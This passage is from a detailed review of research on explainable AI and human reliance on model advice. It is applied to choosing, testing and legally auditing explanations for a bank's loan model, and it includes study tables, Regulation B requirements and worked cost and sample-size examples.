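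The experiment varied only the format, but photographs and ingredient lists differ in many ways, and neither was designed to be more faithful or sparser than the other. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that a property that helps people in forward simulation will also help them make decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment study is another reason, since showing people two weights instead of eight helped them predict the model's output but did not clearly improve their own price estimates.

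### Explanations against a confidence score

When a model is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that this was the situation in nearly all the earlier experiments that they reviewed. Explanations had helped people, but the model alone did better still:

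| Decision | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting a person's income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen during surgery (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

Such results cannot show whether people understood the explanations or just trusted the model more. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive. In the third, they answered questions from the LSAT, a reasoning test for law-school applicants. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. The study recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed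 each version of each task. They took around 17 seconds per review and about a minute per LSAT question.

Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw reasons for the recommended answer, and some saw reasons for the two most likely answers. In an adaptive version, people saw reasons for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. For reviews, the reasons were highlighted words or phrases, and for LSAT questions they were short written arguments.

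On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People working with the AI were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw its confidence score and 88 per cent when they saw highlighted reasons for its answer. No explanation helped significantly more than the confidence score in any of the tasks. This fits Guo and colleagues' calculation that the explanations added little to people's own judgements of reviews.

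The averages combine opposite effects. Giving reasons only for the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, these reasons made people less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions, but about 5 points more accurate on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily recognise most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help, and so learned to be careful with the AI.

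The confidence score was hard for explanations to improve on because it already showed where most of the AI's mistakes were. The AI was wrong about 8 of the 50 reviews in each set, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 on which it was less confident. Someone who followed the AI on the 25 reviews where it was more confident and read the rest carefully would have missed only one mistake.

#### What changed besides the format

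Two of the comparisons come closer to testing a property of explanations. Explanations that give reasons for both answers are longer than those that give reasons for one, so comparing them partly tests the effect of length. The longer version did not significantly change overall accuracy in any task. But it also differed in content, because it included reasons against the AI's recommendation. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study with beer reviews, people seemed to follow wrong advice less often when they saw reasons for both answers, presumably because they noticed the case against the recommendation. Listing eight weights instead of two would not necessarily have that effect.

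The other comparison concerns faithfulness. For the reviews, some people saw words that LIME had chosen to explain the classifier, while others saw phrases that one of the researchers had picked as convincing evidence for each answer. These phrases made sense to a reader but did not come from the classifier. In the adaptive version, replacing LIME's words with these phrases did not significantly change accuracy on beer reviews (*p* = 0.19) or book reviews (*p* = 0.43).

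The result suggests that an explanation can do as well in this kind of test without describing the model. It doesn't show that faithfulness has no value in an advised decision, because the phrases were also more sensible than LIME's words, and any benefit from that could have cancelled out a loss from unfaithfulness. The LSAT arguments were even more clearly unrelated to the model's reasoning, since one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer choice, including the wrong ones. When people followed bad advice more often after reading one, they had been persuaded by a good argument for a wrong answer rather than by the model's actual reasons.

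People again gave higher ratings to explanations that did not help them decide. On beer reviews, 70 per cent found the AI's help useful when it came with adaptive explanations, compared with 57 per cent when it came with only a confidence score.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) also found that a model's predictions improved people's decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further. People had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change that ability.

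### The effort of checking

Reading a short review takes about as long as checking an explanation of it, so people may see little reason to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations. In their account, people weigh the effort of solving the problem or checking the advice against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

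Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. People had to say which of four exits was connected to the start, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake. The researchers made the maze larger to make the task harder, and in some versions gave the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") to make checking harder.

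They report the effects on what appears to be a log-odds scale. Converted to odds, the results were:

| Comparison | How many times higher the odds of following wrong advice were | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation against drawn route, small maze | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation against drawn route, medium maze | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No explanation against drawn route, large maze | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
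| Written route against drawn route, medium maze | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Written route against drawn route, large maze | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
| Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents for a right answer, large maze | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

The drawn route reduced overreliance in the large maze. The written route contained the same information, but people who saw it did no better than people who saw no explanation. Since both were equally faithful, the difference came from the format. Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance, which supports the view that people choose how carefully to check.

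The evidence that explanations help more on harder tasks is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues take the small-maze results as confirming that an explanation makes no difference on an easy task, but the interval for the effect includes both a large benefit and a large harm. They predicted a benefit in the medium maze and did not find a clear one, though an eightfold difference in odds would also fit the data. They did not directly test whether the explanation had a larger effect in the large maze than in the small one.

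The researchers had also tried the idea on questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped early because there seemed to be no large effect. They suggest that the hard version wasn't hard because people could skim the long passages for keywords. At least 7 of 17 people in one group reported skimming or searching. But if researchers can call a task too easy whenever an AI explanation doesn't help, the theory becomes difficult to disprove. In a stronger test, they would measure how long people need to solve each task and check each explanation, then predict the effect before running the experiment.

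#### Making the mistake obvious

Vasconcelos and colleagues then tried to make the AI's mistakes in the large maze even easier to see. In one version, the drawn route stopped when it reached a wall. In another, the part beyond the wall turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line followed wrong advice.

Of the explanations in these experiments, the stopped route is the closest to a sparse one, because it leaves out part of the path. The 16 people who saw it did better than people with no explanation, but the comparison with the complete route was inconclusive. The omission may have helped because it showed people that the AI had failed. A loan officer sees no such sign when a sparse explanation of a loan decision omits a feature.

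The blue line also requires software that can detect when the AI has crossed a wall, so that the colour changes at the right point. Few real systems can detect their AI's mistakes, and software that can do so could withhold the answer instead. A bank's model, for example, cannot mark the applicants it is wrong about, because nobody yet knows who will repay.

#### Why this does not fully explain Bansal's results

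According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, judging reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment was too easy for explanations to save any effort, and the LSAT arguments were too hard to check. This can explain why explanations did not reduce overreliance, but not why reasons for the AI's answer sometimes increased it. If an explanation saves people no effort, they should follow wrong advice just as often as they would without one.

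The difference could arise because an LSAT argument sounds convincing when someone merely reads it, while a list of turns gives people no reason to believe that an exit is correct unless they trace it through the maze. The baselines also differed, since people without explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study still had a confidence score, while those in the maze study had only the AI's answer.

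In the maze task, a complete route that crosses no wall proves that the exit is correct. Feature attributions don't provide this kind of proof. A loan officer given a faithful list of weights can check every product in the sum and still not know whether the applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations such as SHAP do not necessarily show people whether a prediction is true.

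This may also help reconcile two papers whose titles seem to conflict. The subtitle of *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) states that explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", while the other paper is titled *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). Complementary performance means a person and a model together do better than either alone. An explanation can improve a person's decisions without reaching that standard, as happened with the fake hotel reviews.

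### Right advice with a wrong explanation

The danger in the experiments so far was that a convincing explanation would lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, but a bad explanation can also do harm when the recommendation is right. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 136 people who identified birds from photographs. Participants first chose a species on their own, then saw the AI's advice with an explanation and could change their answer. Everyone saw both correct and incorrect explanations, which were in words for some people and example images for others.

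Baer and colleagues summarise the result by saying that people were less accurate when explanations were incorrect, particularly if they knew little about birds. Unlike experts, who can check an explanation against what they know about a species, beginners may have only the explanation to rely on.

Morrison and colleagues varied the correctness of the explanation as well as its format. They did not compare the words directly with the example images because they were concerned that the two did not contain equivalent information, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). The same concern applies to Buçinca and colleagues' comparison of photographs with ingredient lists.

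However, correctness here is not quite the same as faithfulness. According to Baer and colleagues, the incorrect explanations were inconsistent with the birds in the pictures. An explanation that mentions a red wing on a brown-winged bird is wrong about the bird, but it could still be faithful if the model had mistaken brown for red. Buçinca and colleagues' AI made this kind of error when it mistook apples for avocados, and a truthful report of the error gave people a reason to reject its advice. Morrison and colleagues' results therefore show that false statements about a bird can harm people's decisions, but not what happens when an explanation describes the bird accurately and misrepresents how the model identified it.

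#### Harm that remains after the advice stops

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied what people learn from incorrect explanations. They asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. One group had no help, and the other three had the AI's advice alone, with correct explanations, or with incorrect explanations. The participants then classified buildings without the AI.

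People who received incorrect explanations did worse both with the AI's help and afterwards on their own. Spitzer and colleagues analysed people's understanding of the task and found that they had picked up faulty reasoning. If the AI correctly labels a church as Gothic but its explanation cites the wrong feature, the person gets that church right but may look for the wrong feature in the next one. A bank that measured accuracy only while its staff had the model's help would miss the harm to their unaided decisions.

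This experiment also varied correctness, but again only by making statements true or false, in this case about the building. Neither this experiment nor the bird study tested anything between correct and clearly incorrect explanations, so a bank can't use them to determine whether a small loss of faithfulness matters to its loan officers.

Spitzer and colleagues were partly concerned with language models, which can explain an answer in a way that doesn't match how they produced it. A person may then get a correct answer with a fluent but false explanation. Most people who ask a language model about an unfamiliar topic don't know the answer, like the beginners in Morrison and colleagues' study.

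#### When bad explanations fail to persuade

People don't always accept a bad explanation. Cabitza and Natali (2024) found that misleading explanations of accurate advice influenced people solving logic puzzles. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, seem to have found something different when they asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. They gave some participants plausible explanations with low faithfulness, which they call bogus explanations. These participants followed the AI less often than participants with no explanation, and people generally kept to their own intuitive choices.

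One possible reason is that most people have opinions about songs, so an explanation gives them something to disagree with. An explanation's logic may also matter. An abstract reposted by beSpacific as *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* reports that people found deceptive AI-generated explanations less credible when the stated reason did not support the conclusion. Neither trust in AI nor a reflective style of thinking necessarily protected people from the deception.

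Without access to the model, a reader can notice that a reason does not support a conclusion or contradicts what she knows, but she cannot tell whether a sensible reason is the one the model used. Decisions made with AI advice are therefore a poor test of whether explanations are faithful. Bad logic and false facts can change what people decide, while an unfaithful explanation that sounds reasonable and happens to be true may leave their decisions unchanged. Such an explanation would harm the compliance officer much more than the loan officer.

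### Doctors and other professionals

Most of these participants were online workers with little at stake, and Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that professionals may weigh effort and risk differently. A doctor has more reason to avoid a mistake than someone paid a few cents per maze, but she may have less time to check the AI's advice.

Studies with clinicians have mainly varied the format or wording of explanations. According to Morrison and colleagues, Du and others found no significant difference in how clinical practitioners relied on example-based and feature-based explanations, although different kinds of practitioner preferred different formats. Calisto and others gave radiologists written explanations of mammogram classifications that varied in assertiveness. They did not record the radiologists' decisions before showing the AI's advice, so the study cannot measure how often the advice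 changed a decision. Spitzer and colleagues cite a healthcare study by Kayser and others that comes closer to varying a property such as faithfulness or sparsity. It found that the factual correctness of explanations affected how useful they were.

Experience affects people's attitudes differently across studies. Morrison and colleagues describe a chess experiment in which more skilled players trusted the AI less, and a manufacturing study in which more experienced practitioners were more accepting of explanations.

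Professionals also differ from online workers because they often know something the model does not. Guo and colleagues show that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker, but their result assumes that she already knows how the model's inputs and output relate to everything else she knows. A real loan officer who has just spoken to an applicant has to work out whether the recommendation already accounts for what she heard.

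A faithful explanation that lists every feature could help the officer with this. Suppose the applicant mentions several recent credit inquiries, and the model has already lowered the score slightly because of them. If a sparse explanation leaves the inquiries out, the officer may assume that the model ignored them and count them against the applicant a second time. She could see from the full list that the recommendation already includes them, if she read that far. None of the experiments above tested this. To test it, researchers would have to give people relevant information about each case, vary whether the model had already used it, and compare short and complete explanations of the same recommendation.

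## Surveys of needs and the choice of explanations for deployed systems

Few experiments cover the exact decision that a bank or hospital needs an explanation for. Asking people what they want from an explanation is easier than running an experiment, and their answers vary with what the explanation is for.

### What people ask for

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed 35 specialists in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, and 32 online workers who owned financial assets. Both groups rated the importance of 12 properties from 1 to 5 for several uses of an explanation:

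| Use | What the person is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Model improvement | Find and fix the model's faults |
| Capability assessment | Learn what the system can and cannot do |
| Decision support | Make a decision with the system's recommendation |
| Adapting control | Adjust how the system works with their data |
| Domain learning | Learn about the subject, such as investing |
| Auditing | Check that the system meets legal or other requirements |

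The workers skipped model improvement because most had no experience with it. All the workers imagined a system that helps people invest, and each specialist imagined one of five systems, including one for loan applications.

Decision support is the loan officer's use and auditing is the compliance officer's. These are the average ratings for seven of the properties:

| Property | Specialists: decision support | Specialists: auditing | Workers: decision support | Workers: auditing |
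|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.14 | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.78 |
| Completeness | 3.11 | 4.37 | 3.59 | 4.19 |
| Compactness | 3.31 | 3.03 | 2.84 | 2.62 |
| Robustness | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 3.49 | 4.19 | 3.72 |
| Shows how certain the model is | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.38 | 4.12 |
| Open about the explanation's own limits | 4.11 | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.28 |

Completeness here means that the explanation covers everything the system uses. Compactness, a broader idea than sparsity, means that the explanation gives only necessary information and does not overwhelm people.

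Of the 12 properties, completeness had the largest difference in ratings between these two uses. The specialists rated it 1.26 points higher for auditing than for decision support, and the workers rated it 0.60 points higher. This matches the argument that a compliance officer needs the full list of factors more than a loan officer does.

The specialists also rated compactness slightly above completeness for decision support and far below it for auditing. The difference of 0.20 for decision support could easily be chance with 35 people, but the difference was larger for capability assessment (4.00 for compactness against 3.23 for completeness). The workers preferred completeness to compactness for every use. Neither group rated compactness above faithfulness for any use, so the survey doesn't support the idea that people would knowingly accept a less accurate explanation to get a shorter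 one.

Liao and colleagues report that the specialists' ratings of the properties depended on the use (*p* = 0.038). The test statistic reported with it implies a far smaller *p*-value, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint, but the result is significant either way. The type of system made no significant difference, but only about seven specialists considered each system, so this is weak evidence that the results apply to every field.

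The two groups disagreed most about how an explanation should adapt to its reader. The workers gave explanations tailored to their needs and preferences an average rating of 3.88 across all uses, compared with 3.14 from the specialists. For decision support, the specialists gave a higher rating to being able to ask follow-up questions (4.29, compared with 3.81 from the workers). Liao and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have rated this highly because the research literature often recommends interactive explanations.

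Both groups wanted explanations to state their limits. A bank could easily do this by adding a line such as "eight smaller factors are not shown" to a short explanation. This might keep people from treating a partial explanation as a full one, as participants did in Kulesza and colleagues' music experiment. None of the experiments covered so far tested whether such a warning works.

### Why a preference is not a benefit

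People in the survey rated written definitions of the properties and did not use explanations to do a task. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these opinions may not reflect how people behave.

The rating scale also let people give every property a high rating. The specialists rated both faithfulness and robustness at 3.8 or higher for every use, although the two conflict for many nonlinear models. A survey that made people trade one property against another would have shown which they valued more.

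People can also prefer the explanation that helps them less. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) reports that participants found text explanations of a car's behaviour more usable than decision trees or programs, even though the text was less useful for predicting what the car would do. Buçinca and colleagues' participants also preferred the ingredient lists that led them to accept more wrong advice.

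People may not read a long list, even though the workers gave compactness low ratings. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with 26 practitioners, 12 of whom used explanations to study models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 said they concentrated on the top five to eight features. If gender had come ninth, a complete list would not have helped them find it. A bank could avoid this problem by putting forbidden features at the top of the compliance officer's list, however small their weights.

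Liao and colleagues suggest using the importance ratings as weights. A researcher would score an explanation method on each property, multiply each score by the property's rating for a given purpose, and add up the results. A low total would be a warning against using the method for that purpose.

This calculation is flawed when some failures are unacceptable. With the two groups combined, the auditing ratings are 4.66 for faithfulness, 3.60 for ease of understanding and 2.84 for compactness. If an explanation loses one point on faithfulness but gains one on each of the other two, its total rises by 1.78. An explanation that hides gender could therefore earn a good total by being short and clear. A compliance officer needs a minimum standard for faithfulness that high scores on other properties cannot offset.

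### How practitioners choose a method

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods that explain an existing model. They could give several reasons for choosing a method:

| Reason | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement, or well documented | 52.9% |
| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
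| User-friendly for the people who will read it | 23.5% |

The most common reason for choosing a method was convenience for the person installing it. Only four people (11.8 per cent) checked their explanations with a user study, and 23.5 per cent did not check at all whether the explanations were correct. Yet 76.5 per cent said the method had helped significantly or moderately, so many of them must have relied on impressions.

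About 71 per cent of these people worked in universities and only three of the 34 wanted explanations for regulatory compliance, so the survey provides little evidence about how banks choose explanation methods. It does suggest that popularity is a poor reason to adopt a method, since many of its users probably chose it for convenience.

Researchers who invent explanation methods seldom test them on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences. Researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness in 56 per cent of the papers, but to have run a user study in only 11 per cent. The language model agreed with a human reader on 88 per cent of the 25 answers checked. A bank looking for research to support its choice of explanation will therefore find many more faithfulness scores than results with people.

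### One loan model and several legal tasks

A bank's explanations also have to satisfy the law. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires banks to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the rejection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, interprets this requirement in its *Comment for 1002.9*.

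The commentary does not require a particular number of reasons, but it states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be accurate, and the lender cannot leave out any principal reason. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

A notice can meet these requirements without helping the applicant get a different decision. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list just "length of residence". The applicant may guess that they should stay longer at their address, but they can't learn from the notice how much longer, or whether that alone would change the decision.

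#### Two accurate notices for the same applicant

The commentary allows lenders to choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

These comparisons can produce different notices. Suppose a bank adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 78. An applicant has 60 points:

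| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 32 | 12 |
| Debt | 15 | 22 | 7 | 20 | 5 |
| Income | 25 | 28 | 3 | 38 | 13 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, comparing the applicant with people who just passed gives credit history and debt, while comparing them with everyone gives income and credit history. Both notices describe the points correctly, but the choice of baseline determines whether the applicant is told about their debt or their income, even though the model only adds up points.

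#### What an audit adds

A compliance officer checking whether the bank treats applicants fairly may need to find a factor far too small to appear in a notice. Suppose a model scores an applicant 0.03 below the pass mark. The four largest factors lowered the score by 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and gender, the ninth largest, lowered it by 0.04. Without the penalty for gender, the applicant would have passed. Removing any of the larger factors would also have changed the decision, so a notice that lists the top four looks reasonable but conceals the discrimination.

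Auditors can also check for disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a rule that appears neutral, as when a model disadvantages women by penalising applicants from women's colleges. The legal basis for this check changed when the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the Act does not cover disparate impact under this rule.

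The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the CFPB had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the Act came into force. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not agree with it.

The change does not permit a bank to reject someone because of their gender, so the bank still has to know whether its model uses gender directly. A cautious bank would also keep comparing outcomes for men and women, in case the courts reject the CFPB's reading.

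### A procedure for choosing explanations

No published result tells the bank which explanation to give each person, but it can set up its own comparison. It would name the decision that the explanation is for, define a correct answer and decide which errors cost most. It would then pick a few properties to try, simulate their use and test the best candidates on real users, including a group with no explanation. For the loan model, the plan might look like this:

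| | Applicant | Compliance officer | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to change before applying again | Whether gender affected this result | Whether to approve the loan |
| Correct answer | A change that the model would approve | Whether changing only gender changes the output | Whether the borrower would repay |
| Costliest error | Spending months on a change that does not help | Clearing a model that used gender | Approving a loan that the borrower does not repay |
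| Properties to try | Accuracy over realistic changes, with few options | Faithfulness to even the smallest effect of gender | Short and complete versions of a faithful explanation |
| Comparison group | The shortest notice the law allows | Inputs and outputs only | Recommendation and confidence score only |

#### Decisions and correct answers

There is good evidence for choosing an explanation by starting with the decision it will support. The better method differed between Chen and colleagues' two tasks, and Buçinca and colleagues' forward simulation test did not show a difference that appeared when people made decisions. A bank that tests explanations on a convenient task instead of the real one could therefore choose the wrong explanation.

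Defining a correct answer requires some judgement. The bank's lawyers have to decide whether the compliance officer is looking for any weight on gender or only for a weight that changes the result. The bank can then calculate the correct answer by running the model again. It can do the same for an applicant's proposed change.

If the compliance officer wants to know how often gender changes a result, the bank can reverse the gender on every application and count how many results change. She would still need an explanation to find out how gender came to have an effect.

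Correct answers are hardest to obtain for loan decisions. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar about evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) point out that a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The bank can test its officers on old loans whose outcomes it knows, but all of these went to people it approved. Such a test can show whether an explanation helps officers spot bad loans, but not whether it helps them approve good applicants whom the bank would have rejected.

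#### The costs of different errors

The bank also has to put a cost on each kind of error, because the most accurate officers may not be the ones who save it the most money. Suppose a bad loan costs $10,000 and turning away a good borrower costs $1,000. The bank tests two explanations on 1,000 applications:

| | Bad loans approved | Good borrowers rejected | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
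| Short explanation | 40 | 20 | 60 | $420,000 |
| Complete explanation | 20 | 60 | 80 | $260,000 |

Officers make fewer errors with the short explanation, but the complete one costs the bank $160,000 less. A rejected borrower might weigh these errors differently, so the calculation depends on whose losses the bank counts, which no experiment can decide.

#### Properties worth trying

The alien study and Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with law students give good reason to include the forbidden feature in explanations for the compliance officer.

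There is much less evidence for the other two. Theory shows that the applicant needs accurate information about changes of a realistic size, but none of the studies covered so far compared short and complete explanations on real applicants looking for recourse. No study shows that loan officers need a particular property either. The shortlist for these two is a guess, so the bank should try both short and complete versions.

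Stumpf and colleagues propose checking faithfulness and robustness mathematically before involving people. The faithfulness check makes sense for explanations that claim to describe the model, since testing a false one in a user study would waste people's time. A strict robustness check might remove the explanation that is most useful to the applicant, because Fokkema and colleagues proved that recourse and robustness can be incompatible.

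They also include trust among the main measures for an audit, which is risky because an auditor may trust the system after understanding it or after seeing an explanation that hides the problem. The bank would learn more by altering a copy of the model so that it uses gender, then counting how many auditors notice.

#### Simulation before a user study

Proxy users can help the bank discard explanations that lack the information a task requires. They are a poor way to choose between two explanations that both contain it, because Nofshin and colleagues, in their experiment with people, found statistically significant support for fewer than half of the differences that the simulation predicted.

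#### Real users and real time limits

The final test should use the bank's own staff and applicants, with the time they normally have. There is only weak evidence that time limits change which explanation is best, but using the real limit takes little effort and avoids guessing its effect.

Stumpf and colleagues describe a study design for hospital nurses that a bank could adapt. The nurses would choose which patient to admit to intensive care, then see the AI's recommendation, in some cases with an explanation, and could change their minds. The researchers would report performance separately for right and wrong recommendations to detect any increase in overreliance.

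A bank testing explanations should ask loan officers for their own decision before showing the model's recommendation only if they work that way in practice. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment study, the harm from showing the model's weights disappeared when people estimated the price first. If loan officers usually see the recommendation first, a test that has them decide beforehand could miss harm that the explanation causes in their actual work.

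The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Suppose an explanation would increase the share of wrong recommendations that officers catch from 50 to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, the bank needs about 390 decisions about wrong recommendations in each group. If each officer judges 40 applications and the model is wrong about 8 of them, the bank needs about 50 officers per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same officer tend to be alike. A small bank may not have that many officers, and would then have to share a study with other lenders or accept a less certain result.

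#### A group with no explanation

Including a group that sees no explanation is one of the best-supported parts of the procedure. Explanations did not clearly help more than a confidence score in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, and some did harm in the apartment study and in Goyal and colleagues' loan study. A bank that compared only a short explanation with a complete one could pick the less harmful of the two and believe it had helped its staff.

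The law requires the bank to give applicants some reasons, so the bank can use the shortest legal notice as the baseline for testing its new one. It can then measure how many people in each group identify a change that would get them approved.

### The case against separate explanations

Suppose the bank follows this procedure and ends up with different explanations for the applicant, the compliance officer and the loan officer. Some of the resulting problems would not exist if all three saw the same explanation.

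The explanations could appear to contradict each other. The applicant with 60 points might receive a notice giving income and credit history as the reasons, then hear from a loan officer that the main problems were credit history and debt. Both explanations are accurate, but they are based on different comparisons. An applicant who doesn't know this could reasonably suspect that the bank is making up its reasons.

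Separate explanations also take more people to test. With two candidate explanations and a comparison group for each of the three tasks, the bank needs nine groups. If it had already settled on one explanation for everyone, it would need six, since it would still have to test that explanation against a comparison group in every task. At 50 people per group, tailoring adds 150 people, and the bank may have to repeat some tests whenever it replaces the model.

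The most serious objection is that a firm with several explanations can show regulators the most flattering one. Suppose a bank has five methods, and each leaves gender out of its top four factors for 20 per cent of the applicants whose result depended on gender. If the methods made these omissions independently, at least one would leave gender out for about 67 per cent of those applicants. In practice the omissions partly overlap, so the figure would probably be lower, but each additional method gives the bank another chance to find an explanation that leaves gender out.

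This danger exists even if the bank doesn't lie. The bank could give an explanation that leaves out race and gender, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's did, and defend it as faithful by a common measure and short enough to suit its reader.

There is also little evidence for tailoring. No experiment has clearly shown that, with the same model, people do better with a sparse explanation on one task and a more faithful one on another. Even people who want explanations to fit their use disagree about which properties suit a given use. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest prioritising robustness for regulatory audits, while Liao and colleagues' participants rated faithfulness and completeness higher for auditing.

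### Keeping the explanations consistent

A bank can avoid much of the conflict by drawing every explanation from the same calculation. The compliance officer would receive the complete list of factors, and the applicant's notice would contain the top four in the same order. However, the factors that lowered a score most are not always the ones worth changing. An applicant looking for recourse may need a separate calculation, and the bank would have to explain why its results differ from the notice.

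Each explanation could also include the question it answers. "These factors lowered your score most compared with people who just passed" is longer than "income and debt", but it shows the applicant the comparison. The high ratings for openness in Liao and colleagues' survey suggest that people would welcome this. The bank could check in its user test whether they understand it.

A regulator could require a firm to register one explanation method before seeing any results, so that the firm can't choose the most flattering explanation. The regulator could also ask for the model, or for the right to submit made-up applications and see the outputs, so that its auditors don't have to rely on the firm's choice of explanation. These proposals have no experimental support.

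#### A model that people can read

Another reply is to replace the complicated model with one simple enough to read directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues favour such models where feasible. The bank's points system is an example. Its rules are the whole model, so a copy of them must be faithful, and the compliance officer can see at once whether they award points for gender.

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues offers a little evidence for this approach. Seven of the nine respondents who used only human-readable models said that this had helped them significantly, compared with 15 of the 34 who used other methods. The difference could be due to chance, and people who choose simple models may also have simpler problems.

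Even when a model is readable, someone still has to choose which explanation to give. The two notices for the applicant with 60 points came from a model with only three factors. The apartment model was also a plain weighted sum, and seeing its weights did not always help people. A compliance officer would not learn from reading the rules that a college admits mostly women.

A simple model could also predict repayment less accurately, and the bank would then make more bad loans or turn away more good borrowers. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that no readable version is known for many modern systems, including large language models. But loan models often use a manageable number of recorded facts about each applicant, so a bank can train a readable model and compare its accuracy with the complicated model's on past loans. It should do this before it pays 450 people to test explanations.
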